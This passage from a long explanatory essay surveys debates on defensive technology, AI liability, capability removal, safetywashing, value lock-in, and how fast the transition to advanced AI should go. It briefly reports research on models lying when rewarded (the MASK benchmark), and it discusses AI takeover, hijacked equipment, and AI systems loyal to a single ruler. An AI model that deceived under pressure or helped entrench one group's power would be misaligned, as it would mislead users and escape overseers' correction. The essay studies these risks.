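- In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding such flaws, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The aim was to let them repair important software before attackers had similar models.
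- The British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, with about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control.
- Entrepreneur First, which helps people start companies, set up a programme for defensive technology that Buterin's essay inspired, according to 80,000 Hours.

The contest is unusual in having a clear measure of success. But software that finds flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so it protects people only if the owners of vulnerable systems get it before attackers do and install the repairs.

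Funding protective technologies has an advantage over restricting dangerous ones, because a protective project needs only one funder, while a single laboratory can undermine a restriction. If ten foundations each have a 30 percent chance of recognising a good project, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will. If ten laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment to be safe, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will go ahead with it.

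Private money alone is unlikely to fund enough protection. Clean air in a public building, for example, protects visitors who pay nothing for it, so the owner has too little reason to install filters. As Nielsen notes, Buterin admits that maximising profit won't always direct investment well but doesn't say how markets should change.

### Liability and an emergency brake

Liability could change what companies build without requiring a regulator to decide which technologies are safe. Buterin prefers liability to rules based on today's technology. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, proposed safety duties for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million, well below the bill's threshold.

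Buterin would first make the people who use AI liable for the harm it causes, since they decide what it does. This would encourage companies to build tools that follow a user's intentions instead of systems that act on their own. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold the companies that build and provide AI liable. His most original suggestion is to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable too, which would give laboratories and data centres a strong reason to secure their machines before an AI system could take them over. But even a large company can't pay for more damage than it is worth, so liability gives too little protection against the worst disasters. Buterin also points out that it wouldn't restrain the military.

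If Buterin became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that lets them run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every machine or none, so nobody could exempt favoured users. Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could easily achieve as much as a century of complacent work, though he offers no evidence for that ratio. The proposal makes d/acc less purely accelerationist, because although he would prefer to build defences first, he would accept a temporary slowdown if they weren't ready.

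### Can developers remove only the dangerous abilities?

Barnett doubts that anyone can separate useful AI from dangerous AI. General-purpose agents could greatly speed up technological progress, which is why they would be so useful and also why people worry about them. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are safer, but he expects them to do much less for human health because medical progress depends on whole industries. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they also required large-scale production of liquid helium. He thinks an AI able to speed up all these industries would have to be general, and therefore risky.

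A made-up example shows what a partial separation might look like. Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data, and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 90 to 80 percent, while the previous model scored 30 percent. The removal doubles the model's failure rate, from 10 to 20 percent, but cancels only a sixth of the improvement over the previous model.

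A result like this would mostly support Barnett, because it would suggest that a model that can write and debug complicated programs can also work out much of what it needs to know to break into them. If the developer also published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough skill and computing power could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

Dangerous knowledge of biology may be easier to separate from a model's other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), trained models from scratch without text on dangerous biology. The models remained poor at the subject even after further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about it, and leaving the text out did not worsen their results on unrelated tests. General reasoning can't easily replace rare facts. But these models were small, and they could still use the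 information if someone put it in their instructions. A more capable model might also work out more of the missing facts.

Even if people can't remove a general agent's dangerous abilities, they can still control who uses it first and for what. Anthropic, for example, gave defenders early access without first having to make the model harmless. Such a head start helps only if the defenders make their repairs before other companies release a similar model.

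### When safety research improves capabilities

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful. Safety researchers helped develop a method that trains models on human judgements of their answers. The method made chatbots more helpful and better behaved, and also made them a commercial success, which drew more money into the race to develop AI.

Safety research that also speeds up dangerous capabilities can still be worthwhile. If a project brings a safety method forward by six months and a dangerous capability forward by two, the safety method gains four months relative to the capability. This is hard to calculate in practice because researchers need a measure of safety that doesn't simply measure general ability.

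In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether existing tests provide one. They ran many language models on a range of ability tests, combined the results into a single capability score, and calculated how closely each safety test correlated with it. A correlation of 0.8, for instance, would mean that general capability accounts for 64 percent (0.8²) of the differences between models on the safety test. Several popular tests, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, followed general capability closely, but others, such as some tests of bias and power-seeking, did not. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

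An improvement in safety can be real even when it correlates highly with capability. A model that knows more, for example, repeats fewer myths. But companies already have commercial reasons to make their models more capable, so this kind of safety will probably arrive anyway, and extra money for it does little to change which technologies come first. Funders should also be careful with low correlations, since a badly designed test might correlate weakly with everything.

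Many of the same researchers later designed the *MASK* benchmark (2025) to separate honesty from knowledge. It first uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then puts the model in a situation that rewards lying. A model counts as dishonest only if it contradicts its own belief, not if it is simply wrong. Larger models gave more accurate answers but weren't more honest. Safety funding could close this kind of gap, which greater capability doesn't seem to close automatically.

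### Predicting which technologies will do harm

People have often been wrong about what an invention would do. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, thought it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber.

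Nielsen finds that well-informed people disagree even about the direction of the effect:

| Technology | Why it might be protective | Why it might be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kept for retaliation | They deter a first attack | They can destroy a country |
| Missile shield | It stops incoming missiles | A protected country may be readier to strike first |
| Brain-computer interfaces | They could help people keep up with AI | Companies or governments could use them to influence people |
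| Vaccines | They prevent disease | An attacker could protect its own side before spreading a germ |
| Geoengineering | It could limit climate change | It could disrupt the monsoon that crops depend on |

Opinions about which technologies reduce risk also change. Nielsen points out that in 2002 Bostrom recommended superintelligence and surveillance as technologies that reduce risk, and he suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as differential technological development. He thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, and that fireproof building materials and safer aircraft are easy to classify. But he doubts that the category is clear enough to guide funding for a new technology with long-run effects. He also objects that the approach assumes the cure for technology is more technology, which gives more power to the people who build it.

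Sandberg agrees that such forecasts are often unreliable, but lists conditions that make them easier. Sometimes a technology's defining feature is what makes it dangerous. Physicists knew long before they built a nuclear bomb that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Forecasts are also better if a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. General-purpose technologies, such as AI, are the hardest to judge. It is therefore easier to justify funding a specific protection, such as encryption that a quantum computer can't break, than to label a whole branch of AI research good or bad.

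A technology can also be dangerous at first and protective later, if researchers need an early version of it to invent the safeguard. Nielsen recommends that independent groups with different outlooks regularly reassess which work reduces risk.

### If someone else builds it anyway

If a company or country gives up a dangerous technology, a rival may develop it instead. Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" is that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. Sandberg's survey of past bans partly supports this, since none was completely effective. Bans worked best when the technology needed large and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when one authority could decide. In the 1990s the US government largely failed to stop strong encryption from spreading, because anyone could copy the code. An international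 ban on lasers designed to blind people came into force in 1998, before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low.

The most advanced AI has features of both groups. It needs huge data centres and chips that only a few companies can make. But demand is enormous, and smaller organisations can often match a leading system a few years later. A permanent ban therefore looks much harder than a delay.

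A delay may be enough, though. In the earlier example, the world had no defence for the first four years after the weapon arrived, so delaying the weapon by four years would remove the danger. Nielsen compares bans to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also notes that opposition to nuclear power seems to have stopped or delayed some types of reactor without a direct ban, by making them too expensive to develop.

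How much rivals matter also depends on the kind of protection. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine or a repaired program, works without the attacker's cooperation, but a safety technology protects people only if the developers of the dangerous system use it. One laboratory might learn to make its own AI trustworthy while a careless competitor's system remained just as dangerous. Publishing safety methods and making them cheap would help, but some developers might still skip them to save time.

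Substitutes can spread without agreement between rivals if they are cheap and good enough. Solar panels now compete with coal on price, so even buyers who don't care about the climate may choose them. A safer kind of AI could spread in the same way only if it were about as useful as the risky kind, which Barnett thinks is impossible.

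## How could early choices about AI become permanent?

Changing the order in which technologies arrive can prevent a disaster, but many of its other effects may fade as new inventions and governments replace old ones. A choice can shape the distant future only if something preserves the goal behind it and something stops rivals, rebels and accidents from overturning it. Past rulers never had both of these safeguards for long, but advanced AI might provide them.

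### Lock-in and path-dependence

An outcome is path-dependent if early events change its odds. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which early events leave little doubt about the outcome. Suppose the world will end up with one of two constitutions, each with a 50 percent chance. If a treaty permanently changes the odds to 60 and 40, the outcome depends on the treaty but is still open. If the treaty changes them to 99 and 1, it has locked one constitution in. If the odds move to 60 and 40 for a century and then return to even, the treaty's effect has disappeared.

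*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in as a large fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Ord's book *The Precipice* instead describes it as a state that is almost impossible to change. Rule by an immortal dictator who could change the laws at any time but never wants to would be lock-in under the first definition but not the second. The first definition also covers good outcomes, such as a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation.

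### Why past regimes ended

Finnveden and colleagues list several reasons governments have failed to last. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Foreigners can also force change without an invasion. Japan had almost given up guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Leaders die, and their successors want different things. New technology changes what people believe. The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism spread. Rebellions often succeed because soldiers refuse to defend the government.

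A world government with AI soldiers would have no foreign enemies and no army that might mutiny. Its AI systems wouldn't age, and once people had invented everything important, new technology would no longer destabilize the government. Removing only one of these threats might do little to help a government last. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

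### Storing a goal

A written law becomes ambiguous when circumstances change, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by new technology. With AGI, an institution's founders could store a mind instead of a text. They could discuss difficult cases with an AI system until it understood their purpose, or perhaps scan a founder's brain and run it as software.

Digital error correction could then keep the stored mind intact. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has a 1 percent chance of flipping between checks, and each check resets every copy to the majority value. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With nine copies, it is wrong once in 82 million, and with 21, about once in 30 quadrillion. These figures assume the errors are independent, so the institution would have to keep copies in many places in case an earthquake destroyed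 one of its data centres.

The founders would also need AI systems that pursue the goal. Nobody knows how to guarantee this, but their task would be easier in some ways than the one AI companies face. Human-level systems would be enough, and a dominant institution could ban competing AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive to check. If nobody solves the problem before AGI spreads, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to rule the world, rather than politics to carry on as before.

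Keeping the goal unchanged while the AI learns is the least certain step. Perfect copying doesn't help if new experiences change a system's goals. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind and give it only the information it needed. It could also give several copies the same evidence in different orders and look for disagreements. AI workers could return often to a tested state, while less experienced copies supervised them.

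If some argument regularly changed the AI's values, a cautious institution could ban the argument, or even stop philosophy altogether. This might sometimes be necessary to preserve the institution's values. If careful moral reflection leads everyone to the same conclusions, an institution with very different values could keep them only by forbidding that reflection.

### Preventing disruption

Finnveden and colleagues then suppose that the institution has overwhelming military and economic power, for instance because most of the world's great powers agreed to create it. It could keep spare equipment around the world to survive local disasters. Ord has put the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, the institution would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. Its chances might be better, because asteroids and supervolcanoes mainly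 threaten civilisation by blocking sunlight, and AI systems could run on nuclear power.

To prevent rebellion, the institution could assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year, while world output per person was about $13,000. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If it fell tenfold per decade, watching one person for a year would cost less than $900 after 20 years. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such close surveillance would be necessary, since the institution might only have to control powerful weapons and unauthorised space travel.

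The arrangement could still fail. A cyberattack might do more damage where power is centralised, and someone might secretly build a better kind of AI than the institution trusts itself to use. In a few billion years the society might meet an alien civilisation of equal strength, and eventually usable energy will run out. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They argue that this is feasible and say much less about whether anyone would create such a society.

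### Six ways to make choices last

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by William MacAskill, argues that early choices are fairly likely to have very long-lasting effects, and that people alive today may see it happen. He discusses these mechanisms among others:

- **AGI-enforced institutions.** A government could have AI enforce its constitution and reload the original version to check later ones. Rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if they could inspect each other's military AI.
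- **Concentrated power.** A world dictator would face no foreign competition and wouldn't have to listen to critics.
- **Space settlement.** If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the first owners could keep them indefinitely. It would then matter greatly whether ownership went to whoever arrived first, to the highest bidder or by some fairer rule.
- **Very long lives.** If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself.
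- **Designed beings.** Rulers could create a population that sincerely supports them. Even without a dictator, people might give their successors the moral views of the day, and so end the change that new generations bring.
- **Self-modification.** A religious zealot could make their own faith impossible to shake, and might then hold power for centuries.

Most of these mechanisms depend on AI that reliably does what its owners want, so they would probably become possible together or not at all. Space settlement is a partial exception, because ordinary property rights could be enough to make early choices last, even if nobody intended to control the future.

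### From ten years to forever

A ruler could make temporary power permanent by repeatedly extending it. MacAskill imagines a world government that can stay in power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then secures another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

If the government had a 5 percent chance of losing power in each period, and each period were twice as long as the last, it would have a 60 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, but it would almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk also halved from one period to the next, the government would have a 90 percent chance of lasting forever. Permanence therefore requires the risk to fall quickly enough, and so does humanity's survival in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

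Finnveden and colleagues add that a society with some fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state will probably enter one eventually. A 0.1 percent chance each year adds up to a 63 percent chance over a thousand years. This holds only if at least one possible state is stable.

MacAskill thinks powerful people would try to lock in their own beliefs, and he cites a long history of rulers suppressing rival ones. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars in southern France killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. But another of his examples shows that such efforts can fail. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake, but she died after five years on the throne, and Elizabeth I soon outlawed the Catholic Mass. History is good evidence that rulers want lock-in, but the claim that they could achieve it depends on future technology.

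### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose one of the two constitutions leads to a future worth 1 and the other to a future worth 0. At even odds, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If events this century changed the odds to 79 to 21 in favor of either one, the variance would fall by a third, to about 0.17. The expected fall would be the same if this century had a one in three chance of settling the outcome completely and the odds otherwise stayed even.

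He expects most of the fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. Those two would account for less than a sixth of the present variance, and conflicts between human values and institutions for much of the rest. The estimate is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, and it depends on AI arriving fairly soon. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three.

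### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson disputed an earlier version of this argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that living forever doesn't keep values stable. Cities, companies and nations can last for centuries, but their values often change, and software decays even though it doesn't age.

Finnveden and colleagues could reply that a company can't bring back its founders as they originally were to judge a new proposal, but an AI institution could. This reply answers the comparison with companies better than the one with software, because an unchanged mind might misunderstand a changed world, much as an old program stops working on new machines.

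Hanson also says immortality doesn't lead to dominance, since immortals could compete with each other. He doubts that one AI system could improve so suddenly that it took over the world. MacAskill expects a single country or alliance to pull ahead, because an intelligence explosion would grow faster than exponentially. Suppose a country's capability is inversely proportional to the years it has left before a theoretical moment of infinite capability, and its rival is six months behind. When the leader has ten years left, it is 5 percent ahead. With one year left it is 50 percent ahead, and with five weeks left it is six times as capable. Real growth would hit physical limits before capability became infinite, and the lead would also shrink if the rival stole or copied the leader's AI.

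Hanson adds that any power on Earth would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years. Those who disagree with him largely accept this, but it would still leave such a power without alien competition for a very long time.

MacAskill would like institutions strong enough to limit competition between countries while people reflect on their values. Hanson objects that such institutions might themselves cause lock-in, and he thinks values would converge much faster under them than under open competition. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, since they think some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from taking over permanently.

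In a more recent post, Hanson suggests that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find gentler ways to make cultures adapt.

### Competition between values

A reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether natural selection would continue among several immortal institutions with conflicting values. It might, because keeping values stable takes resources. Suppose one group carefully checks that every new AI system shares its values, and another skips the checks and so expands 0.1 percent faster each year. If they start at the same size, the second group will be about 150 times as large after 5,000 years. Its values will keep changing, and some of the new versions will spread faster than others.

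A patient group could instead copy whatever strategy grows fastest and pursue its own values later. Finnveden and colleagues think competition would stop favouring particular values if AI systems were equally good at gaining resources regardless of their final goals. That is plausible if checking successors takes few resources. If it continues to take many, only a dominant institution or secure borders could prevent selection. Even then, early events could influence the result, because each group's best strategy depends on which other groups exist.

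### Chatbots and shared beliefs

Researchers can already study lock-in on a small scale. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines a loop in which a chatbot learns opinions from its users, repeats them, and learns again from the users it has influenced. The users treat the chatbot as an independent source, so they count their own opinions twice.

In their mathematical model, the group becomes confident of something false if:

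(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much the chatbot trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the chatbot. A trust value of 1 means giving the other's belief full weight. With 100 users and both trust values at 0.1, the product of all three is 1. If the product is 1.1, confidence grows more than a hundredfold in 50 trips around the feedback loop, while new evidence arrives at a steady rate. People's first random errors then outweigh everything they learn later. If the product is 0.9, the effect of the feedback fades and the group finds the truth. The model leaves out fact-checking and conversations between users. A large population also doesn't necessarily reach the threshold more easily, because people tend to give each voice less weight as the group grows.

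Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people and a trusted authority. The simulated people debated four topics from an online forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority summarised their views, and they updated their beliefs after hearing the summary. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on all four topics converged near 0.1 or 0.9.

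Real people may behave differently. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions before and after they read forum comments, then had six language models imitate each person. The models' answers changed more often than the people's did, but by smaller amounts, and didn't reproduce the people's initial opinions. Small errors like these could build up over 200 rounds of a simulation.

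Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations on a website that offered free access to ChatGPT models for a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

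They also followed the most active 1 percent of users and adjusted for factors such as time and language. All six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Each update lowered the three measures that fell most by about 0.11 standard deviations of the variation those factors didn't explain, and the other three by 0.04 or less.

These effects are small, and their cause is uncertain. Users may have brought different tasks to the new versions, and the topics people mention aren't the same as their beliefs. One year of data also can't show that a change is permanent. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) has stronger evidence for one half of the loop, from randomised trials in which language models made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026),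 the complete loop, in which the next models are trained on this more uniform writing, is still unstudied.

It may also be possible to weaken the loop. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) reports a simulation in which training models to recognise repeated evidence reduced the amplification. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced diversity and creativity better.

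### Assistants that remember old values

A personal assistant could slow moral change without making everyone alike. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose values adapt to changing circumstances while an AI assistant pulls them back towards its slightly outdated picture of what they care about. If circumstances change steadily, a person's values lag behind by this number of time steps:

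(α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is the assistant's influence, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the person, and w is how quickly the person learns from experience. The table uses the model's standard value of 0.05 for w. The last column shows how long a person takes to close half the gap after a sudden change in circumstances, calculated from the same equations.

| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's updating speed (λ) | Lag behind steady change | Time to close half the gap |
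|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | 20 steps | 14 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 25 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 80 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps | 27 steps |

In a model by Tomašev and colleagues, people stop using an assistant that misjudges their values, but they don't notice if they and the assistant fall behind together. The researchers call this a trust trap and describe the result as value lock-in. In one simulation, a strongly influenced population still seems trapped when the run ends, 120 steps after a shock. But at the standard settings, the equations imply that 37 percent of the initial gap would remain by then and would keep shrinking. The old values would last forever only if people stopped learning from experience altogether.

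Habits of relying on AI can also last because they become too hard to give up, even as the benefits shrink. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes this pattern by extending the economist Brian Arthur's theory of lock-in.

### If early choices fade

If values always drift back to the same course, humanity's early direction makes little difference in the long run. The main questions left would be about timing, such as how soon people get the benefits of AI, and about whether humanity survives.

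Improving values can be worth more than speeding up progress, even if the improvement has only a small chance of becoming permanent. In the illustrative 10,000-year future used to explain Ord's framework, a 1 percent improvement in values is worth 600 if it lasts and about 1 if it fades after a century. Moving all progress forward by a year is worth 9 at most. The improvement in values is therefore worth more on average if it has at least a 1.4 percent chance of becoming permanent. At a 10 percent chance, it is worth about 61.

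Some people who expect most effects of our choices to fade over time make an exception for human extinction. MacAskill replies that even extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty. He puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth at better than even, provided most other mammals survived. If no species did, he gives aliens about a 50 percent chance of settling the region. If both chances are 50 percent, the region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases, so preventing extinction would mostly affect who lives there.

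As Barnett also argues, an AI takeover would probably leave an AI civilisation in place of a human one, so the long-term case against takeover depends on predicting that the AI civilisation would be worse. MacAskill argues that someone who accepts that prediction has no strong reason to dismiss similar predictions that one human government would lead to a worse future than another. A sceptic could still oppose both extinction and takeover for the sake of people alive today, without forecasting the distant future.

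## Does a faster transition fix better or worse values in place?

If some values or institutions become permanent during the transition to advanced AI, the pace of the transition matters in two ways. The date of the transition affects who is in charge when it begins and what they believe. Its length affects how much people can learn and correct before their choices become final.

A small model shows when a later date helps. Let V be the expected worth of the future if society fixed its values today. In each year of waiting, V grows by a proportion g as people's values improve, and there is a chance h that something takes the choice away from them, such as extinction or a coup by people with terrible values. If such an event leaves nothing of worth, the expected worth of the future after a wait of t years is:

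V × e^((g − h) × t)

Waiting helps if g, the yearly rate at which values improve, is greater than h, the yearly risk of catastrophe. If g is 0.5 percent and h is 0.2 percent, a 50-year wait makes the future 16 percent better on average. If h is 1 percent, the same wait makes it 22 percent worse. If values are deteriorating, g is negative, and waiting does harm even if h is zero. Nobody has measured g, and people who argue about pace and values often disagree about whether it is positive.

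### A narrow target

Time to think is worth more if a very good future is hard to achieve, as MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, a collection of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse. The essay "No Easy Eutopia" describes a hundred billion happy, free people with advanced science, no war and little animal suffering. Many people would call this close to ideal, but it could still contain a serious mistake that its inhabitants never noticed. For example, they might own conscious computer programs as property or give each one a vote, and each policy could be a serious mistake on some reasonable moral view. Programs owned as property may live much worse than they could have, while programs with votes may soon outvote the humans, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important.

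MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a toy model in which the worth of a future is the product of several independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five scores, the average future is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth is worth only 0.07.

In this model, a little extra wisdom makes a large difference. If a slower transition raised the average of each score from 0.5 to 0.6, the average worth of the future would be about 2.5 times as high. But if it lowered each average to 0.4, for instance because people became more dogmatic, the worth would fall by two-thirds. A narrow target therefore makes the effect of the transition's speed on values matter more, but doesn't by itself favour a slower transition. The model also has no negative scores, so it leaves out futures worse than extinction.

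It could be worth accepting some extra risk of extinction in exchange for better values. MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 percent, but expects the future after that to be worth only 5 to 10 percent of the best that people could feasibly achieve. If the figures are 80 and 10 percent, a delay that added one percentage point of extinction risk would break even if it raised the future's value from 10 to about 10.13 percent of that best. His estimate of the future's value is a personal judgement, though, and in his 2022 book he had put it below 1 percent.

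Katja Grace, writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks that care might deserve priority over maximum speed even if there were no chance of extinction. Going as fast as possible means accepting whichever future can be reached first, and early AI systems shape the ones that follow. A world whose first human-level AI was a software copy of a human brain, for example, would probably develop differently from one that began with language models.

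People can do better than the first path only if they compare several and are free to choose among them. If each path's worth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the first is worth 0.5 on average and the best of three is worth 0.75. But if competition picks the most profitable path, and profit is unrelated to worth, the average stays at 0.5 no matter how long people spend looking. Companies have already largely settled the choice in Grace's example by building language models.

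### Have values been improving?

Two centuries ago, slavery was legal in much of the world and almost no country let women vote. If this kind of progress continues, a later transition will fix better values in place. In the essay "Convergence and Compromise", MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to doubt that the progress will continue.

People learn their values from the society around them, so they would probably see any trend that led to their own society as progress. The causes of past improvement may also be temporary. Many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, and the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after years of pressure from the US government. Modern liberal values might have spread because they suit industrial economies that need educated workers, and that cause would disappear if AI did the work.

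Many past reforms also depended on people who could protest against their own treatment. Farmed animals can't organise such protests, and by 2025 factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Engineers could design conscious software that never complained. The old methods of reform may therefore not solve the moral problems that AI raises.

In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) compared survey answers from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread in national averages grew by 141 percent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 percent on whether children should learn obedience. The share of people who considered obedience important fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan.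 Most of the divergence came in the earlier surveys, and countries in the same region became more alike.

*Emancipating Sexuality*, which uses the same surveys, found that support for individual freedom was rising, and the trend continued in data up to 2014. Both findings can be true. If support for a particular freedom rose from 30 to 70 percent in half of all countries and stayed at 30 percent in the rest, the average would rise to 50 percent while a 40-point gap opened between the two groups.

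None of this shows whether people are getting closer to the right values, because a survey measures only what they believe. Forty years is also a short time, and the survey questions concern matters such as divorce and obedience. The choices that AI might make permanent include who owns other star systems and what rights software has, and few people have thought carefully about those.

Even if values tend to improve over time, a short delay might do little to improve them. Suppose the quality of a society's values rises by one point a year on average but also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of ten points a year. After four years, the average gain is four points and the standard deviation is 20, so the chance that values have improved is only about 58 percent. After 400 years, the average gain is 400 points and the standard deviation is 200, so the chance is about 98 percent. Moral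 progress is therefore a much better argument for waiting centuries than for waiting a few years.

### The long reflection

Ord, MacAskill and others have proposed a long reflection, in which humanity would first make itself reasonably safe from extinction and then work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) cites a research agenda that suggests this might take perhaps tens of thousands of years. Other proposals range from centuries to a million years. Ord estimates that even a million-year wait would lose humanity only a small fraction of the galaxies it could otherwise reach.

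Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects to the politics of the long reflection. Extracts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* explain that ordinary choices often add up within a few decades to changes that would be impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take something like a world government. People who grew up in a static society might come to think it ideal, and if a small group could veto any proposal to end the reflection, it might last forever.

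Ord replies that neither he nor MacAskill wants to stop all change. In his version, people would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and keep developing safer, narrower tools. This answers the complaint about a static society, but somebody would still have to enforce a ban on superintelligence in every country for thousands of years.

Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, worries that people would get worse at thinking during a long reflection. People who misunderstand the world lose out in business, science and war. If the economy stopped growing, one person could get richer only at another's expense, and people would use moral arguments to compete for wealth. Larks points out that Japan shut itself off from most of the world for over two centuries without making any great advance that he knows of, but he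 admits that the proposal may not require an end to growth. Competition also doesn't reliably reward good values, since the slave trade was profitable for centuries.

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, similarly suspects that moral philosophy can't be done in isolation. According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, it may also be impossible to secure humanity first and choose its values later, because measures that reduce extinction risk can close off moral options. For example, a world government that inspected every laboratory might prevent an engineered plague, but it would also largely settle who rules.

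In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai (2026) thinks that more time for reflection isn't enough. In Dai's view, people are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, flattery and plausible theories easily mislead them, and much of their morality is a competition for status. They would need a very long time to correct these flaws before they could safely build superintelligence, and they might fail. Dai's main hope is that humanity has somehow made moral progress over thousands of years and might continue if nobody gains the power to stop it. Ord largely agrees but would make the world safe first. Dai answers that flawed people could end the correction early out of overconfidence, so the world wouldn't be safe until they had corrected most of their flaws.

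Dai has also worried that something like China's Cultural Revolution could break out while humanity was deliberately delaying AI. Its believers might end the delay and rush to build a superintelligence with their own values. Past upheavals have often faded, and China dropped most of the Cultural Revolution's programme within a few years of Mao's death. With AI, its leaders might have made the programme permanent before that happened. If each decade carried a 5 percent chance of such a takeover, the risk would be 40 percent over a century and more than 99 percent over a thousand years. Ord, however, expects dangers of this kind to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

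### Who is in charge

An early transition looks better to someone who thinks the leading countries are unusually decent now. Suppose a future shaped by democracies is worth 10 and one shaped by a dictatorship is worth 2. If democracies have a 70 percent chance of leading the transition today but only a 50 percent chance in 20 years, waiting lowers the expected worth from 7.6 to 6.

However, a rapid transition could change the leading countries themselves. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by MacAskill, warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once they no longer need people as workers or soldiers. A head of state might have AI systems loyal to one person instead of the law. In the example, if moving fast created a one-in-three chance that a leading democracy became a dictatorship, the expected value of going early would fall to about 5.7, slightly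 less than the value of waiting for a slower and safer transition.

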